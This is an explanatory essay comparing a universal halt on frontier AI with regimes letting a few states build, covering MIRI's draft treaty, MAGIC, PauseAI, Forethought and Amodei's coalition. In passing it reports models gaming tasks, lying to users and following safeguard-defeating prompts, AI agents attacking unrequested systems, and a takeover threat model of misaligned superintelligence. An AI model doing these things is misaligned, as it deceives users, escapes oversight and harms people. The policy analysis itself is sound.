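# A global halt on frontier AI compared with a regime that lets only a few states build

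## The two regimes and the test for comparing them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the training and research aimed at surpassing them. Many researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies think that further advances could end in catastrophe. They worry most that superintelligence, AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Some proposals for preventing this would halt frontier development everywhere, while others would exempt one or a few states, or one joint project. Supporters of an exemption usually defend it as better than an uncontrolled race. Whether it is also better than a global halt is a separate and harder question.

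### Why so few states can build at the frontier

Developers train a model by using specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well, which takes a vast number of arithmetic operations. The total number of operations is the training compute, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the field, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible sustained rate for Nvidia's H100 chip, that run would take one chip some 40,000 years, or 100,000 chips about five months.

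Few countries can assemble chips on that scale. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traces 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, though this count doesn't account for their size.

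Skilled people are somewhat more spread out. Stanford HAI counts about 220,000 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States and about 50,000 in India, which ranks second in a dataset that leaves out China. China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. In 2025 American organisations released 50 notable models, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5. Any rule about who may build at the frontier would therefore apply to a field that is already very unequal. An exclusive regime would give the countries already ahead a legal right that others lack, while a halt would require the United States and China to give up the most.

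### Who may build, who decides and when it ends

An exclusive regime lets one or a few states, or one joint project, develop frontier AI and bars all others from doing so. The states that may build are the permitted states, and the rest are the excluded states. A universal halt, also called a moratorium or pause, is an agreement that bars every state, company and joint project from advancing frontier AI until stated conditions are met.

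| | Exclusive regime | Universal halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who may build | One or a few permitted states, or one joint project | Nobody |
| Who may not | All excluded states and their companies | Every state, company and joint project |
| Who decides | The permitted states, or the members of the joint project | The parties, with the leading AI states likely to have most weight |
| When it ends | The ban on outsiders may outlast each advance by the permitted developer | When the parties find that the stated conditions hold |

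*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a pure example of an exclusive regime, in which MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any outside training run above a compute limit, and would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. MAGIC would first build systems that were provably safe but no more capable than existing ones, then expand their abilities slowly. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait. All member states would share the benefits. Other exclusive regimes could be much narrower, allowing only a single state or a group of allies to build.

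The fullest model of a universal halt is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP for everybody, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and restrict research into better training methods. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could keep making specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The treaty would restrict research because better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed limit on compute alone would permit ever stronger models.

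The two designs have more in common than their names suggest. Hausenloy and colleagues also proposed 10^24 FLOP as the limit for outsiders, so either regime would prohibit much the same training runs for a company in Brazil or a ministry in France. The main difference is that an exclusive regime exempts a few states. Much of what makes a halt hard to police would also make an exclusive regime hard to police.

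A halt also does not make states equal in every respect. The draft treaty puts the same limits on what each party may build, but it gives authority over the rules to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, with room for others later.

A universal halt could end in an exclusive regime. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until the danger has passed, which could take decades, and one of their possible conditions for lifting it is a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of such exit conditions, assumes that everyone outside that project would remain under the original restrictions. The study adds that if the exit condition requires a particular state to take part in the project, that state gains considerable influence over whether the halt continues. The choice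 between the two regimes is partly about whether a sole project starts now or only after a period in which nobody builds.

### Why the baseline matters

A baseline is the alternative against which an institution is judged to do good or harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unrestrained race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, an exclusive regime 4%, and a halt that holds 1%. Compared with the race, the exclusive regime lowers the risk by six percentage points, which gives an excluded state some reason to be grateful for it. Compared with the halt, the same regime raises the risk by three points, which the excluded state bears for the sake of a project that others run.

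Halts can also break down. If a halt holds with probability p and otherwise collapses into the race, its overall risk is p + 10(1 − p) per cent. This is below 4% only if p is greater than two thirds. If a collapse after years of stockpiling chips would be worse than the original race, p would have to be higher still. So attempting a halt can be the wrong choice even if a halt that held would be the best arrangement.

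Published proposals do not always include the comparison that would test them hardest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a US-led project of allied governments and companies. It rightly says that such a project can't be judged in isolation, but it considers "only three alternatives", all of which involve building: large technology companies, national governments, or the allied project. That is a reasonable way to choose among Western projects, but it leaves open whether building is the right course. Hausenloy and colleagues call MAGIC an improvement on the present situation, in which a small group of companies develops AI in secret. Advocates of a halt use the same baseline. Scher and colleagues accept the costs of their treaty because they think racing towards superintelligence is riskier. Both regimes may well be better than the race, but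 that would not show which of the two is better.

### Legitimacy as the right to rule

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers a standard that explicitly compares an institution with its alternatives. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. Their later article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, turns to the UN Security Council's decisions on military force, which are closer to what either AI regime might have to decide.

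On their account, an institution is legitimate when it has the right to rule. Its officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience. The people and states under the rules must also have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like a particular rule. A club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason to follow one that seems silly. Likewise, if the regime were legitimate, an excluded state would have a reason to respect the compute limit even if it thought the limit was too low. An institution can be widely believed to be legitimate, or be useful to a given state, without being legitimate.

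Legitimacy is also a less demanding standard than justice. Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons: people disagree too deeply about what justice requires to coordinate on it, and refusing to support imperfect institutions would block progress towards justice, which only effective institutions can bring. An exclusive AI regime could therefore be unjust in some respects and still have the right to rule.

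Minimal moral acceptability, one of the three substantive conditions, requires that an institution not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of human rights. The condition includes only human rights that hardly anyone disputes: physical security, liberty (meaning freedom from slavery and forced occupations), and subsistence. A two-tier rule about who may train large models does not by itself violate any of these. To condemn an exclusive regime on this ground, a critic would have to show something more, perhaps that it exposes people to a grave physical danger in which they had no say.

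Institutional integrity is how closely an institution's performance matches its declared goals and procedures. The main example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme for Iraq, where more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. A hypothetical example is a World Trade Organization that promises the gains from trade to all its members but keeps shutting the weaker ones out. MAGIC would be open to the same charge if the shared benefits never arrived.

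Comparative benefit is the condition that matters most here. Buchanan and Keohane hold that the case for having global institutions is mainly that they provide goods states could not otherwise obtain, and they measure those goods against what other arrangements would provide. An institution's legitimacy is "called into question" if an institutional alternative would provide significantly greater benefits, is feasible, is "accessible without excessive transition costs" and is itself minimally morally acceptable. A small advantage is not enough, because they deny that legitimacy means optimal efficiency and they count stability as a virtue. Even an alternative that meets all these requirements only casts doubt on the institution's right to rule, and that doubt must still be weighed against the institution's other merits.

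The more of the three conditions an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An institution might fail one or two of them and remain legitimate if no feasible and accessible alternative existed, if life without any institution were "sufficiently grim", and if the institution were able and willing to correct its failings. Defenders of an exclusive regime could use this exception. If the only alternative were a race towards human extinction, people might reasonably tolerate a good deal of secrecy or favouritism in the regime that prevented it. A workable halt would remove that defence. Whether a halt is feasible therefore affects the exclusive regime's legitimacy even when everyone agrees on its failings.

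The full standard also includes a strong presumption that the institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. On this view, the consent of governments that systematically violate human rights confers no legitimacy, though a regime that limits AI may be unable to work without those governments. Outsiders must also be able to get the information they need to judge the institution and contest its goals, and persistent refusal to supply it creates a presumption that the institution is illegitimate. This requirement fits badly with a project like MAGIC, whose designers want isolated computers, compartmentalised staff and secrecy agreements backed by prison terms. A halt would have no frontier project to conceal, though it would have to protect what its inspectors learned.

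### What a halt would have to show

Neither AI regime exists yet, so we have to apply the standard to designs and forecasts. Buchanan and Keohane warn that judging an institution takes considerable knowledge of how its alternatives would work, and we have little such knowledge here. Still, their four requirements for an alternative give us specific questions to ask about a halt.

Whether a global halt would bring significantly greater benefits depends largely on whether equal restraint is safer, since supporters of both regimes appeal to the prevention of catastrophe. A halt would also forgo the medicines and economic growth that a permitted developer might have produced. Fairness affects the comparison less directly. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge the complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions and take an unjustifiable share of the gains, but they think people disagree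 too much about fairness for a shared standard to resolve it. The claim that equal restraint is fairer needs a separate argument.

The feasibility of a halt depends both on whether the parties could detect and stop violations and on whether the leading states would agree to it at all. The objection that states could not enforce a halt is different from the objection that they would not agree to one.

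Could the world adopt a halt without excessive transition costs? Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. The lost capabilities would grow for as long as the halt lasted, so they belong in the assessment of benefits rather than transition costs. Finding the world's existing chips and absorbing the shock to markets are transition costs, but an exclusive regime would incur part of them too, because it also has to hold everyone else below the limit. Only the extra cost of stopping the permitted developer therefore counts against the halt when comparing the two regimes.

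Whether the halt itself would be minimally morally acceptable depends partly on its enforcement, which would involve tracking chips, monitoring training runs and watching researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse these powers, but they expect the present course to carry a greater authoritarian risk. The comparison with an exclusive regime is closer, since that regime needs much of the same surveillance and also leaves somebody with the most powerful systems.

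A halt that failed any of these tests would not count as a rival in Buchanan and Keohane's sense. It could still serve as a moral ideal against which to measure what excluded states give up and what permitted states might owe them in return. Passing every test would show only that a halt is better than letting a few states build. A slowdown, which limits the pace of frontier AI but lets capabilities advance, might be better than either regime, and so might regulation without a ban.

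## The case for stopping everyone

Supporters of a universal halt think the danger comes from superintelligence itself and from how little anyone knows about controlling it. If they are right, the main danger remains even if only a responsible state keeps building. The fullest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work.

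### Why the builder's identity gives no protection

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods. The reason is that developers train these systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, as Scher and colleagues explain. Training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them with any certainty why a model acted as it did, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Current models exploit loopholes in their tasks, lie to users and follow prompts written to defeat their safeguards, although their developers try to prevent this. A far more capable system with the same faults might disempower humanity on purpose, or destroy it as a side effect of pursuing something else, leaving nobody able to correct the mistake.

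The danger is the same whichever country the developers work for. Scher (2025) noted in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early version of the agreement, that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals. But a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would kill its owner along with everyone else.

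MIRI thinks extinction is the probable result of continued frontier AI development, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable, and they say many experts put the chance at about that level. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, assuming AI came to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

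These are personal estimates for AI development in general, not measures of how dangerous a single careful project would be. If present methods make catastrophe nearly certain, it hardly matters who uses them. If the risk is nearer 10%, a careful builder might reduce it to 2%, and then it would matter a good deal who builds. The case for stopping everyone therefore also depends on the claim that care is not yet enough. Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They also doubt that a careful developer could get AI systems to do the missing research, because early systems might be too weak to do it quickly and stronger ones might already be too dangerous to build.

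A superintelligence that did what its makers wanted would avoid this disaster, but outsiders would still have reason to fear it. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control a technology that could give them unrivalled economic and military power. The builder's identity clearly matters in this case, because most people would rather some governments had such power than others. The claim that identity gives no protection therefore applies only to losing control of the AI. An excluded state, however, has reason to fear the permitted project whether or not its builders keep control.

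### From a shared danger to equal restraint

The argument for restraining everyone equally is that any developer still building adds some risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each run an independent 3% risk of causing one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. An exclusive regime that shut down four of them would reduce the risk to 3%, and a halt that held would remove that too. Real risks would not be independent, since developers use similar methods, and the remaining project might be safer without rivals, but it could not eliminate its own risk while it kept building. The argument also assumes that a halt would restrain everyone else at least as well as the exclusive regime would.

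The same premise explains why a halt in the leading countries alone would not be enough. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. MIRI adds that a partial halt slows the most cautious developers and lets the least cautious take the lead.

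The campaign group PauseAI (2024) bases its case for a worldwide pause on incentives. It argues that countries and companies will not give up a competitive advantage for long if others keep theirs. This argument from reciprocity concerns what states can be expected to accept, which may differ from what they owe one another.

A separate objection to unequal restraint is that it is unfair. MIRI's researchers and PauseAI argue mainly from safety and reciprocity, so the fairness argument here is a reconstruction from premises they hold. Frontier development exposes people in every country to a risk of death, including people who have no say in it. A permitted state tells excluded states to stop because of that risk. The same reason applies to its own laboratories unless they differ in some relevant way, and the argument assumes that who builds the AI is not a relevant difference. The permitted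 state is therefore asking others to give up an activity while it continues to expose them to the danger, which is unfair.

PauseAI comes close to this argument when it calls superintelligence too powerful for a single company or country to control. But that objection is about power, and it would apply even if the technology were perfectly safe.

The fairness argument for a halt depends heavily on the claim about safety. Letting every state race would treat them equally too, and only the shared danger makes a halt the better option. The argument would also weaken if the permitted state could build much more safely than anyone else, because that would be a relevant difference.

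### What MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit

A worldwide cap on training compute is an older idea than MIRI's draft. Andrea Miotti, one of the designers of MAGIC, also co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. MIRI's design has changed too. In August 2025 Scher described a treaty of 16 articles with a central international agency and a limit of eight H100 chips outside monitored sites. MIRI published an early version online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The writers admitted in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's page introducing that version, that they were not policy experts and might have made "some foolish mistakes".

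The November 2025 version has 15 articles and doubles the chip limit to 16. It leaves much of the checking to the United States and China, which would use their own intelligence services, while a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the work. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 has the same limits on training and chips.

The central rules concern training compute:

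| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Using a model older than the agreement | Allowed, however much compute went into it |

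A developer planning a run in the monitored band would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the Technical Body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, which would exclude newly invented methods. The Technical Body could exempt work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, even above 10^24 FLOP.

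MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the agreement limits training compute because developers can estimate it before training, whereas they learn a model's abilities only afterwards, when it may be too late. The upper limit is deliberately low. A training run of that size would cost about a million dollars. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took around four times as much compute, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake at once. It also admits that its limit is a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs, and the amount required for any given ability keeps falling.

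### Finding the chips and restricting the research

The limit on chips is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. Under the draft, anyone holding more computing power than 16 H100s in one place or on one fast network would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At a realistic but optimistic speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore train a modest model without monitoring, but a banned run on the same equipment would be impractically slow.

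Each government would have 120 days to find the larger clusters in its territory, register them and move them into declared sites where necessary. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The biggest sites are easy to find because satellites can see their large buildings, heavy power lines and extensive cooling systems. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. To find smaller ones, officials would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers, and governments could pay owners to bring their chips in.

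The smallest clusters are a problem because, under the timetable in Scher and colleagues' appendix, authorities register clusters of 100 chips by day 100 but clusters of 16 only in the second year, long after the 120-day deadline. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a tenfold range that shows how poor the records are. New production will eventually far exceed today's stock, but they argue that old chips still matter because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

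New chips would be easier to track. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the main processors, so monitors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

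The draft would limit research so that better algorithms do not undo the hardware controls. The limits cover new methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. The Technical Body would decide which restricted projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish the prohibited work.

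To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organisations. The Technical Body could also arrange for specialists' employment to be monitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Surveillance of the leading people is therefore conceivable, but a new approach to AI might need only a handful of researchers and ordinary computers. Scher called verifying research one of the plan's weak points.

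### Who decides, and what happens to states that stay out

The United States and China would be the initial members of the Executive Council. They would have to agree on every new policy, and either could veto a decision of the Technical Body. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed, without ratification by the other parties. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying it reflects who leads in AI and keeps the rules flexible.

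Members would normally be barred from exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that refused to join. Those states would also face import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, sanctions and visa bans. To encourage states to join, MIRI also proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes and having richer members share costs with poorer ones.

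If these measures failed and there was credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence, the draft would allow a party, as a last resort, to sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. The Council would review what it had done. Other parties would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the requirements.

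These powers apply to states that never signed, so a coalition would make the halt universal by enforcing it, whether or not every government agreed. MIRI thinks such a coalition could succeed without every state joining, because it would control the chip supply. But it acknowledges that each state outside adds to the cost of monitoring and is somewhere researchers could move to continue their work.

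### Ending the halt and paying for it

The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they face and experts agree on which methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse would also have to be in place, and leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions appear in the accompanying report, and no article of the draft agreement makes them binding. The Council would decide when to end the halt, and the United States and China could each veto that decision.

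Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they want an agreement that could last much longer.

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would mean lost benefits, a lost American lead, financial costs, and risks of leaks and abusive surveillance. They also concede that it would hamper science. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and accept that these might have to be fairly broad within AI.

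Keeping the world's AI chips in use is also risky, because a state that decided to break the agreement would already have the hardware and might move faster than others could respond. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them could delay such an attempt by a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services that depend on the chips. Scher and colleagues choose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring. They write that if monitoring failed, leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

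### PauseAI's proposal and the Statement on Superintelligence

PauseAI wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. Its October 2024 proposal would allow general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if developers could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or if its developers expected it to surpass GPT-4's abilities. An international agency would approve large training runs and the release of models. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be impossible, in which case it thinks the world should never build such systems. It also thinks that even a safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control.

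MIRI's ceiling is ten times lower, and showing that one model was safe would not ordinarily lift it. The two groups also differ on how to begin. PauseAI urges individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately, but recognises that they could not be expected to pause alone for long. MIRI would start with talks between the United States and China and bring in other countries as the agreement took shape. PauseAI's route gives smaller states a clearer claim to a say, but if the treaty had to wait for every UN member, any one of them could hold it up.

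The best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is much shorter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, launched the statement in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

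The current number of signatures is uncertain because two sources show different totals, and the discrepancy is unexplained. The Statement's website showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters kept by the Future of Life Institute had shown 134,015 in June.

Either number is evidence of wide support for a principle, but much weaker evidence of support for a particular treaty. The Statement contains no compute limit, no rules on research and no means of enforcement. It would prohibit superintelligence, whereas MIRI and PauseAI would stop development well before that point, so a signatory could consistently want frontier AI to keep advancing for some time. The condition of public buy-in reflects the idea that people should have a say in a risk to their lives, which is close to the fairness argument. But the Statement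 does not specify whose public counts. An excluded state would want its own citizens included, while a permitted state might think its own voters' approval was enough.

### Stopping advances without banning existing AI

None of these three proposals would require people to give up the AI they already use. MIRI's draft distinguishes between training a model, which changes its internal numbers, and running it, which does not. Hospitals, businesses and private users could keep running any model that existed before the agreement, including the most powerful, and developers could adapt these models within the 10^23 FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues add that a ban on using models whose developers have published the internal numbers would not be feasible anyway.

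The same chips can train AI models and answer users' questions, so inspectors would need a way to tell the two uses apart. Large training runs require groups of chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does. Slow connections between the groups would therefore allow ordinary use but make large-scale training very inefficient, at least with the methods of 2025.

Under such a halt, the strongest general-purpose systems on the market would mostly be old ones, because the limit on new training is below the level of today's best models. These systems might still become more useful as people found better ways to prompt them, and the Technical Body would watch for such gains.

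Once a model can do AI research itself, someone could advance the frontier just by running it. Scher and colleagues write that an agreement would then have to control use as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not obviously do such research. Three months later MIRI cited anecdotal evidence that AI was beginning to speed up development significantly inside AI companies, and models have improved a great deal since then. A halt that began now might need limits on use that the 2025 draft left out, and the longer governments wait, the more a halt will have to restrict some uses of existing AI.

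## The case for letting a few keep building

Most people who would let a few states keep building also think frontier AI is dangerous. They disagree with supporters of a halt about whether anyone can build it carefully enough, and about whether the world could stop. Their proposals range from a single laboratory for the whole world to a loose alliance of democracies trying to stay ahead of China.

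### A moratorium with one exception

When Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC in October 2023, they meant its ban on outside training to cover powerful governments too. The United States and China might champion the project, but neither could train a model above the compute limit on its own. MAGIC therefore includes a moratorium for everyone but one developer. A supporter of a halt could accept its compute limit and chip controls, and object only to the work done inside the permitted facility.

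Even there, the two sides would agree at first, because nobody would be advancing the frontier. MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and look for safer designs that people could understand and keep within known bounds. The two sides would disagree once somebody declared the proof of safety good enough. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would decide this or what would count as proof. Scher and colleagues are more specific about when a halt could end.

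Research allowed under the exception could also make the ban harder to keep. Some of it would look for ways to get the same abilities from a smaller model. If such a method leaked, another developer could use it to make the largest models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet the consortium's findings before sharing them, even with member states. They also admitted that safer designs had little evidence behind them yet, and that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than a variety of research groups.

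### Chips for states that accept inspection

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. Two of the institutions it describes would restrict who can build.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, member countries would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that did not follow international safety rules. An International AI Agency would help write the rules and check compliance. The exporters could enforce this because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain, and because chips improve so fast that a stockpile soon goes out of date. Belfield writes that a refusal "does not have to be permanent". Any state that met the rules could still buy chips and build, so the agreement is closer to a licensing system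 than to an exclusive regime.

The US-led allied project would leave more states out. The American government, its democratic allies and large Western technology companies would pay for a shared computing cluster, which would start as a pilot and expand with each generation of chips. The American government would consult its allies but probably make the decisions itself. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. Private companies would then have to join the project or work below the frontier. Belfield would keep China out because including an adversary would bring "an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft".

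The two schemes could conflict. A state might follow every safety rule and still find that the allied project had bought all the latest chips.

### A joint project with an American majority

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is a research note with a draft treaty attached. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built a global network of communications satellites.

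The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that obeyed the rules would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be allocated in proportion to shares, but companies would get no votes.

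The United States could therefore settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other shareholders could block the United States on these major decisions but never override it. Every founding government would also have access to a switch that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would encrypt its models and split them between the founders, so that no country could take one for itself.

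Anyone else would need permission to train a model above 10^27 FLOP. That is about twice the compute used for Grok 4 and a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, although the project could change the limit. Forethought also wants the project to do training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which the note's author accepts in return for a lead big enough for the project to slow down or stop at crucial moments. The author calls the proposal tentative and does not plan to continue this line of research.

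### A lead for democracies

Dario Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the strategy, Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called it the "entente". Anthropic similarly called for democratic societies to lead in AI and govern its supply chain in its statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit.

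Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) sets out a newer version. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, help defend each other, and promise not to use AI for mass repression. Withholding hardware is meant to limit what outsiders can build, but the plan does not forbid them to build. Inside the coalition, several companies would keep competing, subject to mandatory safety tests. The plan is therefore the loosest of the four approaches and only partly an exclusive regime.

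Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month earlier, argued that the United States and its allies could extend their lead over China from at least several months to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. They would do this by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation.

Amodei has since become more cautious about speed. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) listed him among the signatories of an open letter in July. He then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

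Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as Anthropic has committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law would prevent such an agreement. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting, so his plan is a slowdown led by the states that are ahead.

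### What excluded states would get

| Design | What it promises them | What they could enforce | When their exclusion ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A share of the benefits if they join | No procedure specified | They may join, but the ban on building alone has no end date |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips if they follow the safety rules | No right of appeal specified | When members judge that they comply |
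| US-led allied project | Possibly some information about training runs and safety tests | Nothing specified | No date, and China would probably stay out |
| Forethought's project | Some profits, paid access to models, trade, and respect for their sovereignty | No vote unless they join | They may join, and members would renegotiate the treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045 |
| Amodei's coalition | Chips, defence and economic cooperation if they join | Nothing while they stay outside | When they meet the coalition's standards |

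A state that joined Amodei's coalition would gain access to chips and could build for itself, whereas one that joined MAGIC would gain a share of the benefits but no right to build alone, and it might have no researchers inside the facility. Hausenloy and colleagues want wide participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. They would also lower the compute limit as algorithms improved, so the ban would cover projects that use less and less compute.

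Forethought makes the most detailed offer to states that stay outside the project. They would receive 10% of its shares, half divided equally among countries and half according to population. If 190 countries qualified, a country with 1% of their combined population would receive about 0.08% of the project's shares. It could also buy access to the project's models and trade in products developed with AI, but only members could buy the best chips.

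Outside countries would find these promises hard to enforce. The project's members would vote on whether an outside country was still in good standing, and one that wasn't would lose its profits, its access and all AI-related trade. The shutdown switches and divided models would protect the other founders against the United States, but outside countries would have neither. Countries that make essential chip equipment can bargain their way in by threatening to withhold it, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold. Forethought admits that its list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a say.

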